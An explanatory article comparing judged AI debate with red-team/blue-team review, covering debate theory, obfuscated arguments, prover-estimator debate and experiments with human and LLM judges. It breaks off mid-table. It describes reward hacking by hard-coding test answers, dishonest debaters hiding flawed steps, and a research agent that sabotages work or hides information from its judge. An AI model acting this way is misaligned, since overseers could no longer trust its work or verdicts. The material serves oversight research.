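# Red team and blue team versus judged debate: separating proposers, attackers and deciders in AI-assisted review

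## The three jobs in a review and two ways of dividing them

AI-assisted review is the use of AI systems to check a piece of work before anyone relies on it. The work may be a computer program, a contract, a proof or an answer to a question, and often another AI system has produced it. The review involves three jobs. A proposer produces the work. An attacker looks for what is wrong with it. A decider makes the final choice to accept or reject it.

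Researchers also call the proposer the generator, the author, Alice or the Optimizer, and they call the attacker the critic, the red team, the challenger or Bob. The decider can be a person, a language model, a fixed rule or a test. An AI judge is a language model that makes the decision or gives a score that the decider relies on. A rules-based judge decides using fixed checks, such as a test that passes or fails, and no argument can change the result.

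There are two main ways to divide the jobs among separate components. In a judged debate, two sides argue about a proposal, and a judge reads the arguments and decides. In a red-blue design, an attacker (red) demonstrates defects, a defender (blue) repairs them, and someone or something checks the result, usually by running it.

A decider can err by letting defective work through (false acceptance) or by rejecting or flagging sound work (a false alarm). A figure for one error means little without the other, because either is easy to avoid alone. For example, a decider that accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Proposers can introduce a further problem, reward hacking, which means raising the score developers use to train or select a system without doing the intended task any better. The standard example is a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers.

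### One bug, four reviews

A subscription company might calculate renewal dates with a small function that takes a date and returns the same day one year later. The specification adds that if that day does not exist in the following year, the function should return 28 February. The author forgot that clause, and the code just adds one to the year. Given 29 February 2028, it tries to build the date 29 February 2029, which does not exist, and crashes. The bug is easy to miss because a leap day is one day in 1,461, so even a thousand random test dates would miss it about half the time.

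Suppose first that the model that wrote the function also reviews it and signs it off, doing all three jobs. Whatever made it overlook the leap day while writing may make it overlook the leap day again while reviewing. This risk is real but can be overstated. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs that a theorem prover had shown to contain security holes, asking the model that had written each one for a security review. The models flagged 70. Reviewing therefore brought out knowledge that they had not used while writing, but they still missed the holes in about a fifth of the programs. Every program was vulnerable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same models would flag sound code.

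A second look can also introduce errors. Earlier research summarised in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and sometimes makes it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives two programming examples. In one, the reviewing model found a necessary condition that was missing from the draft. In the other, the reviewer replaced a correct condition with one that failed hidden tests, treating a delicate boundary case as something to tidy up. The leap day is a boundary case of this kind. Self-review had opposite results for the two models in the study, OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The suggested explanation is that Claude, which took 86 seconds per task against Codex's 39, had already done more checking before submitting its draft, so a second pass had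 less to find.

The company might instead ask a different model, acting as a single AI judge, to accept or reject the function. This removes the author from the decision, but the same model is still both attacker and decider, and it has to check the leap-day case without being prompted. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers of this kind did poorly. Ten recent models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece had a correct partner, written by the same author for the same request. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, while the other three were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

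The strict models were mostly just stricter, not better at telling wrong code from correct code. Reviewers told the two members of a pair apart in only 4% to 19% of cases. Reviewers can be scored by the share of wrong code they reject minus the share of correct code they reject. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the code scores 0. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. The reviewers had only the information that the experiment supplied, and better-equipped ones might do better.

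Adding another reviewer of the same sort doesn't obviously help either. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports a test on programming problems in which a model wrote code, a reviewer commented, and the model edited once. The pass rate was 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two independent reviewers. On the hard problems, 36 of 57 programs passed with one reviewer and 34 with two. Both results were within noise of the model's results without review.

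In a judged debate, the company would have one model defend the function and another attack it, while an AI judge reads the exchange. The attacker now has only one task, and if it thinks of the leap day, it can point to a specific input, 29 February 2028. The judge can then check that date, which is far easier than searching the calendar for a bad one. The 2018 proposal that brought debate into AI safety research is based on the hope that debate makes judging easier in this way.

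But suppose the defender replies that the date library automatically moves an impossible date to the nearest valid one, as some software does. A judge that does not know this library and cannot run the code must decide which side sounds right. If it chooses the defender, the result is a false acceptance, even though the attacker found the bug. The debate does not change the function, whatever the judge decides.

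In the last design, the attacker must submit a failing test, and a rules-based judge runs it. The test calls the function with 29 February 2028 and expects 28 February 2029. The function crashes, so the test fails and the judge rejects the function. Arguments about the date library, however confident, would not change the result. The defender then repairs the code, and the judge reruns the new test along with all the old ones.

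This is a clear improvement for this bug, but it moves some of the difficulty elsewhere. If the attacker never thinks of the leap day, there is no failing test and the function is approved. If the attacker submits a mistaken test, say one that expects 1 March 2029, a correct function fails it, which is a false alarm. The rule therefore has to state in advance which tests count, for instance only those whose expected answer follows from the written specification. The defender may also hack the reward with a patch that returns the right answer for 29 February 2028 but still crashes on 29 February 2032. That patch passes the existing test, and only an attacker who gets another turn would catch it.

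### Arguments and demonstrations

The most important difference between the two families is what decides the verdict. In debate, a judge weighs arguments about a fixed proposal, so a real defect may count for nothing if the attacker describes it badly, and a well-described defect may count for a lot even if it does not exist. In a red-blue design, the verdict depends on demonstrated defects and their repair. Eloquence does not help the attacker there, but a sound objection also counts for nothing if the attacker cannot demonstrate it. For example, no one can write a failing test to show that a contract clause is unfair or that a function will be hard to maintain, whereas a debate can at least consider such objections.

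A system's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) grouped the roles in multi-component AI judging systems, including adversarial roles that raise objections and verdict-control roles that combine opinions or end the discussion. They found that the same label can refer to a language model told to adopt a persona or to a few lines of ordinary code that stop the discussion once opinions no longer change. "Red team" is just as imprecise. In AI companies it often means people or models that try to provoke bad behaviour from a system, without any blue team.

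Mixed designs are common too. You et al. distinguish judges that work only from the material they are given from judges that gather evidence before deciding, for example by running code or searching the web. Among 34 tool-using judges that they examined closely, code execution and search were the most common tools. In one system in the survey, a critic and a defender argue over safety risks before a judge assigns a risk score, which is a debate with red-team subject matter. A debate judge that can run the disputed function on 29 February 2028 also combines features of both families. If a better argument could change a system's outcome with the same evidence, that system has at least some of the weaknesses of debate.

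### Red teams and adversary evaluation

People divided reviews in both ways long before they had AI. The term "red team" dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later adopted the colours. There, a red team tries to break into an organisation's systems, with the organisation's permission but often without warning its staff, and a blue team tries to detect and evict the intruders. A break-in is a demonstration in the sense above, because the red team either reached the server or did not.

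Even the early usage was loose, however. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, set up a red team and a blue team to examine which contractor should receive an aircraft contract, which sounds more like a debate. After the surprise attack that opened the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israel created a unit that also worked by argument, with the duty of arguing against prevailing intelligence assessments.

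A closer precedent for judged debate is adversary evaluation, a method in policy analysis that evaluators of educational programmes used widely in the 1970s. Its supporters believed that no evaluator is truly objective, so they preferred two opposed teams to one supposedly neutral one. The teams agree on which issues to argue, pool their evidence and present their cases at a hearing, and a neutral referee gives the verdict. Some versions borrowed charges, witnesses, cross-examination and a jury from the courts.

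The method has since fallen out of favour. Critics complained in 1977 that the two sides were often unequal in skill, that judges were fallible, that the issues were hard to frame and that the process cost too much. Defenders replied that most of these complaints were exaggerated or relied on a higher standard for adversary evaluation than for other methods. They conceded only that the issues were hard to frame. Much of this dispute applies almost unchanged to AI debate.

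### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral investigator

The usual argument for having two opposed sides is that each exposes the other's bias. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) adds an economic argument about effort. A single investigator whose pay depends only on the final decision has little incentive to look for evidence on both sides. Two paid advocates can do better, even if nobody involved is biased to begin with.

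Tirole's earlier lecture *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) contains a simple version of the model. A government can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for A and, separately, for B. Searching for either kind takes the investigator effort K and succeeds with probability x. The government adopts a policy if evidence turns up for that policy only, and keeps the status quo if evidence turns up for both or neither.

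The government pays for the search according to the decision it takes, because anyone can see that decision, while the quality of evidence is hard to write into a contract in advance. This creates a problem because evidence for A and evidence for B cancel out. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the point: for the agent, finding both is then equivalent to finding nothing.

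In an invented example of this effect, each search costs $100 and succeeds with probability 0.6. The investigator receives $417 if the government adopts either policy and nothing if it keeps the status quo.

- With one search, the investigator gets paid with probability 0.6. The expected gain is 0.6 × $417 − $100, or about $150.
- With two searches, the investigator gets paid only if exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The expected gain is 0.48 × $417 − $200, or about zero.

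The second search costs another $100 and lowers the chance of payment, because it may turn up something that undercuts the first. Higher pay strengthens the incentive to stop after one search, since each extra dollar adds more to the value of one search than to the value of two. Paying for the status quo does not help either, because an idle investigator would collect that money too.

More generally, with equal pay for A and B, the second search changes the chance of payment from x to 2x(1 − x), which is an increase only if x is below one half. Tirole shows that if x is above one half, no pay scheme based on the decision will get a single investigator to search in both directions. Below one half it is possible but expensive. For example, if x is one quarter, the expected wage bill is 3K for work that costs 2K.

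Now suppose the government hires two people. One receives $417 if it adopts A and nothing otherwise; the other receives $417 if it adopts B and nothing otherwise. When both search, each wins with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so each expects to earn 0.24 × $417, or about $100, which just covers the cost of the search. (The general formula for the winner's pay is K/[x(1 − x)].) If both find evidence, the findings cancel out and neither advocate is paid. But an advocate's own search can no longer lose them the reward, since they have no chance of earning it unless they search. The government gets both searches for an expected $200.

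The result depends on several strong assumptions. The simple model assumes that all evidence comes to light. Tirole notes that if advocates can hide evidence that hurts their own side, the government may keep the status quo because one camp hid something and the other found nothing. By contrast, a single investigator who can hide evidence is tempted to suppress one of two conflicting findings to appear to have achieved something. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, adds that advocates may distort or fabricate evidence, or duplicate each other's research.

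He also describes a case in which advocacy fails completely. A legislature will leave the status quo only if two separate pieces of evidence point the same way. A neutral investigator might look for both. But if an advocate for A is responsible for one piece and an advocate for B for the other, neither will look, because neither can win with one piece alone and each knows that the opponent has no reason to supply the other. The same could happen in a code review if a bug shows up only when someone combines two facts and the design assigns each fact to a different side.

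The order in which the advocates work also matters. Beniers and colleagues let the advocates search over two periods and found that an early success by one can discourage the other, who can then achieve no more than the status quo. The government then also has to pay advocates when the status quo is kept, and they earn more than their effort costs. If the advocates take turns, the government can set the second one's pay after seeing what the first has found. If the first has made a case for change, the second earns a reward for defeating it. The second advocate's position is then close to that of an attacker who receives a finished proposal.

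Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point to another assumption, that the decision maker can commit to basing rewards on the outcome. An AI developer can probably do this more easily than a legislature, because the developer writes the reward into the training program.

In other respects the analogy with AI is loose. Language models do not draw wages, and a developer who already knows the right answers can reward a reviewer for correct verdicts, which the government in the model cannot do. The argument applies best where nobody can check the verdict directly, which is the situation debate is meant for. It applies less well to a red-blue design. Tirole observes that if the government could pay K/x for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do as well as two. This may not hold in every version of the model, since *Partisan Advocates*,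 a later extension to contracts that depend on the information supplied, still favours partisans on cost. But a failing test is evidence that a machine can verify, and a developer can reward an attacker for each one it produces. Where such tests exist, the stronger reason for keeping the attacker separate from the proposer is that one model doing both jobs may overlook the same problems in each.

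## Debate before a judge: the 2018 proposal, its theory and its first tests

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to judge AI work when no failing test can settle whether it is good. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, but this stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from one with a subtle flaw. A second model could point out the flaw, but people may be unable to judge that criticism either, so they would need someone to criticise the criticism, and so on. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, turned this regress into a game that ends when the argument reaches something a person can check.

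### The game

Two AI debaters, which can be copies of the same model, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, instructed for example to choose whichever debater said "the most useful true thing", reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and neither benefits from going easy on the other. The developer trains the model by self-play, rewarding it for winning debates against itself, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

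In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists the beaches or argues for Hawaii, so the debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. That path still carries information about the rest of the tree, because each debater would have taken another branch if it had been better. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't tell whether an opening move was good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished.

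Unlike in a trial, the debaters don't have to defend assigned sides and may give the same answer. A single exposed flaw is also enough for a debater to lose, even if their other arguments stand.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false statement consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency.

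Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a small website on which two debaters, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. The honest debater might say that a certain green spot is the cat's eye. The liar, who has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that there should then be more green above or below it, and the liar has to invent another explanation. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game, but they ran no formal experiment.

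The trick requires evidence that nobody can fake. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

### The comparison with PSPACE

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. Its running time is polynomial, so it may grow like the square or the cube of the question's length, but not exponentially. What the judge can decide then depends on the help available:

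- Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P, those that a fast algorithm can solve directly.
- If one model supplies a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. A completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to find.
- If Alice makes a claim x and Bob attacks it with y, Alice needs an x that survives every possible y. For a question q, the answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.
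- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate lets a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion. She must also state how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether that one number is prime.

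But Bob has to know each time which half is wrong, and in the early rounds he may have to count billions of primes to find out. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

The amount a judge must read need not be an obstacle to debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can solve, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The result does not limit how much the debaters must work out.

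### The digit test

The 2018 paper contains one experiment, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of an image. When those pixels were chosen at random from the bright parts of the image, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They couldn't fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels, and was right 88.9% of the time when both players had to declare their digits first. With four pixels in total, accuracy rose from 48.2% without debate to 85.2% with it.

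Requiring the liar to declare a digit first made a big difference. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge named any wrong digit, and accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The liar could wait to see which wrong digit the pixels suited, instead of having to make the image look like a digit it had already declared.

The baseline isn't fully comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits when alone and between two in the debate. However, the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. The remaining errors were mostly digits that the judge mistook for 8 or 9. This probably happened because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

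The experiment tested the logic of the game more than whether debate would work in practice, since it involved no language and no people. The players chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. This brought them unusually close to the perfect play that the theory assumes.

Irving and colleagues listed many ways real debates might fall short. People may believe whatever they want to hear, or lose track of a long exchange. Some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence, which a single line of argument represents badly. Training might also cycle, with both debaters becoming honest, forgetting how to catch lies, and then losing to a liar. They also admitted that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous".

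### Obfuscated arguments

In experiments reported in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had human debaters argue about physics questions before human judges. They found several dishonest tactics that they could block by changing the rules. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. This is easy with a language model but harder with a person. They found no remedy for the most damaging tactic, the obfuscated argument.

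A dishonest debater might present an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a step at random, it will be sound 999 times in 1,000. If instead an honest debater presents 1,000 sound steps and a dishonest opponent says that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge sees practically the same thing. The judge could tell the two cases apart by checking most of the steps, but a judge who can do that doesn't need a debate.

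Factoring provides a real example. Fast tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim the number is prime by arguing that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false. To identify a false one reliably, and to keep doing so as the range shrinks, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on ordinary computers.

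Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is well known to be hard. They worried more about the physics arguments, in which a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, treats it as established, and repeats. Before long, a debater with a wrong answer has collected enough false assumptions to support it, without knowing which ones are false.

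Honest arguments did not look different enough from dishonest ones to reassure the researchers. They drew two honest arguments as trees, and each already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, and the researchers considered that requirement unreasonable.

This undercuts the hope raised by the PSPACE result. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always find the false half because he had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that a debater could verify with its own computing resources.

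### Writing out the whole argument

Later theorists have tried to build the limits of real debaters into the game. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and look for debate rules that settle hard problems while rarely consulting it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which appeared in October 2026, works in this framework.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, required the debater making the claim to write out the complete reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent points to a faulty step, and the judge rules on that step. The debater can no longer hide a flaw in a part of the argument that nobody has spelled out. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements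 stays constant however long the reasoning is. In their example of a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, a person would have to look at only a few sentences, whatever the contract's length. They also extended the result to judges whose answers vary at random.

This depends on the honest model being able to write that complete text. For a large program, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible, because a model can sometimes reach an answer by a short route of its own when the version a person could follow is too long for it to write. If the debaters instead expand only part of the argument, splitting claims into smaller claims as they go, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

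This approach may not always need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols in which a single model proves its answer when the computation consults an oracle in the same way.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the step-by-step splitting and changed what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks a "yes" is. The debate then goes as follows:

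1. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
4. At the bottom, human judgement settles the last claim.

Alice predicts the direction in which Bob's figures in one round will differ from those in the previous round or from the final human judgement. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong. She is also more likely to receive an initial reward the closer Bob's first estimate is to her answer.

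Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. In the original game, Bob had to name it or lose. In this version, he can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw among ten again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She earns almost nothing because she now has to find Bob's mistake and can't.

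The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who leaves her almost no reward except what she earns by answering correctly. This result is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee the right outcome in any one debate. The proven bound on Bob's computing power also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

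An honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some reasonably small ρ.

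The paper's example of a stable argument is the case for a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. But if an argument has ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10. A dishonest Bob can express 10% doubt about each step, and the doubts may add up to certainty that at least one step fails.

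Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The number needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

If Alice has no stable way to argue for a true answer, the rules reject that answer. The design tolerates rejecting some true answers in order to avoid accepting false ones. This could be a problem in mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might debate only the fuzzier subclaims and prove the mathematical ones in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, which would make Lean a rules-based judge inside the debate.

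An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the authors found and corrected. The corrected theorem still assumes ideal training, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob learns the best response to it.

### Early tests with people and language models

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. A typical experiment gave the judge one right and one wrong answer, with a debater arguing for each. The researchers assigned the sides, unlike in the 2018 game.

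Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to write the arguments and support them with quoted passages. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. The quotations improved the workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

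The writers had not replied to each other, so the group added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges with the story and quotations chose correctly 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

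Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the set-up so that judges could not read the story at all. They saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. The debaters were people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, or the language model GPT-4. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with stronger AI debaters and with both human and AI judges. None of the judges in these results could read the story:

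| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Correct with no help | Correct with consultancy | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate failed in 2022 but succeeded a year later. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues gave three reasons for the change: their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. Later results favour the third reason. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who could not. Kenton, Siegel and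 colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that varying the number of turns made little difference.

Kenton and colleagues also directly tested the effect of the judge's access to information. They ran nine tasks, covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the reading tasks, where the judge lacked the article. Even there, a judge who had the article and no debate did better. On the other tasks, debate helped slightly or not at all.

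So part of the success came from giving judges information that the experimenters had withheld. That can't be the whole explanation, because consultants supplied quotations too. In the human sessions, Michael and colleagues found that consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, and judges still did worse with them. This is probably because a claim gains credibility when a motivated opponent has tried and failed to refute it. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real AI adviser would usually be right more often.

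They therefore also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent also argued, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. That is probably a good trade for a system that must not approve its own mistakes.

The debaters' skill also mattered. Debate brought no gain in the 2023 experiment when GPT-4 argued. In the transcripts, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted was repetition, which may explain the result. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. More skilled experts therefore made debate more reliable but consultancy less so.

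Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made AI experts more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy, though more modestly.

Even the good results warrant caution. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, so the participants in the two groups differed slightly. Judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right only 88% of the time. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judge could trust a quotation because a tool had checked it against the story. Without that tool, they note, a debater could invent a different story and the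 judge could not detect it.

None of the experiments in the table trained debaters by having them play the debate game, although the theory's guarantees apply only after such training. The 2024 self-play study did, and it reported better judge accuracy. Researchers have since tested debate with 2026 models on code, mathematics and logic.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays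 honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

They judged the argument "not strong with current techniques" and wrote that developers need much better techniques before relying on such arguments. The experiments with untrained debaters provide little evidence about the first claim and none about the third. Evidence for the second must also come from theory, whose guarantees hold only for stable arguments and fully trained debaters.

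*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because developers tend to write them after building a system. Established safety-critical industries instead use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues name two of the gaps that remain in the debate sketch. Human judges may repeatedly make the same mistake, which debaters could learn to exploit, and a prover may be able to hide information in the wording of its subclaims.

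## A stronger critic and a weaker judge: tests on code, mathematics and logic

Kenton and colleagues got mixed results from debate when the judge could see everything. A code reviewer normally can too, and the difficulty is telling whether the program works. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate under these conditions, using a judge that sees the whole problem and answer but is a weaker model than the one that wrote the answer. A May 2026 preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gives the details for code and logic, and the June version of the post adds mathematics.

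### Four ways to inform the judge

One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, studies the solution and decides for itself whether to agree. The judge then accepts or rejects the proposer's answer. To find out which part of a debate does the work, the researchers showed the judge four different amounts of material:

- **Answer only:** the problem and the proposer's answer. The post calls this opening-only consultancy.
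- **Consultancy:** the same, plus several speeches in which the proposer defends its answer.
- **Answer and critique:** the answer and the critic's opening statement, with no replies. The post calls this opening-only debate.
- **Full debate:** the answer, the critique and several rounds of rebuttals from both sides.

The consultant defends whatever answer it came up with, which makes consultancy a tougher baseline here than in experiments that assigned the answers.

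Each debater had a weaker judge from its own model family. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B. Two more pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the larger pair, Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, and in the smaller pair, Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B.

The Claude and Gemini pairs did logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and must produce the next grid exactly. The other three pairs did programming-competition problems with hidden tests, from CodeContests+, and olympiad mathematics problems with known final answers, which makes eight pairings of models and subject. The gap between debater and judge varied a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the logic puzzles and its judge 13%, while the larger Qwen debater solved 74% of the programming problems and its judge 65%.

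### Scoring the judge

Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would still score fairly well. In the Claude pairing, it would be correct 60.8% of the time. The researchers therefore needed a measure that also accounts for how the judge treats wrong answers.

The next table uses the preprint's error rates for the larger Qwen pair on code. It shows what the judge would do with 1,000 programs, of which 737 work and 263 don't.

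| Format | Working, accepted | Working, rejected (false alarm) | Faulty, accepted (false acceptance) | Faulty, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 702 | 35 | 160 | 103 |
| Full debate | 703 | 34 | 87 | 176 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of working programs accepted and the share of faulty programs rejected, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. With consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of working programs and rejects 39% of faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. With debate, it still accepts 95% of working programs but rejects 67% of faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of 81%.

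The post relies on macro-F1, which also gives working and faulty programs equal weight. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of program. Each F1 score is 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of programs of that kind that the judge labelled correctly and e is the judge's total number of errors across both kinds. In the consultancy row, e is 195, F1 is 0.88 for working programs and 0.51 for faulty ones, and macro-F1 is about 0.70. In the debate row, e is 121, the two scores are 0.92 and 0.74, and macro-F1 is 0.83.

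### What the critic added

Elasky and colleagues reported these macro-F1 scores for the eight pairings. The last column gives the difference in balanced accuracy between full debate and consultancy, in percentage points.

| Subject and pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
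| Logic, Claude | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +13.1 |
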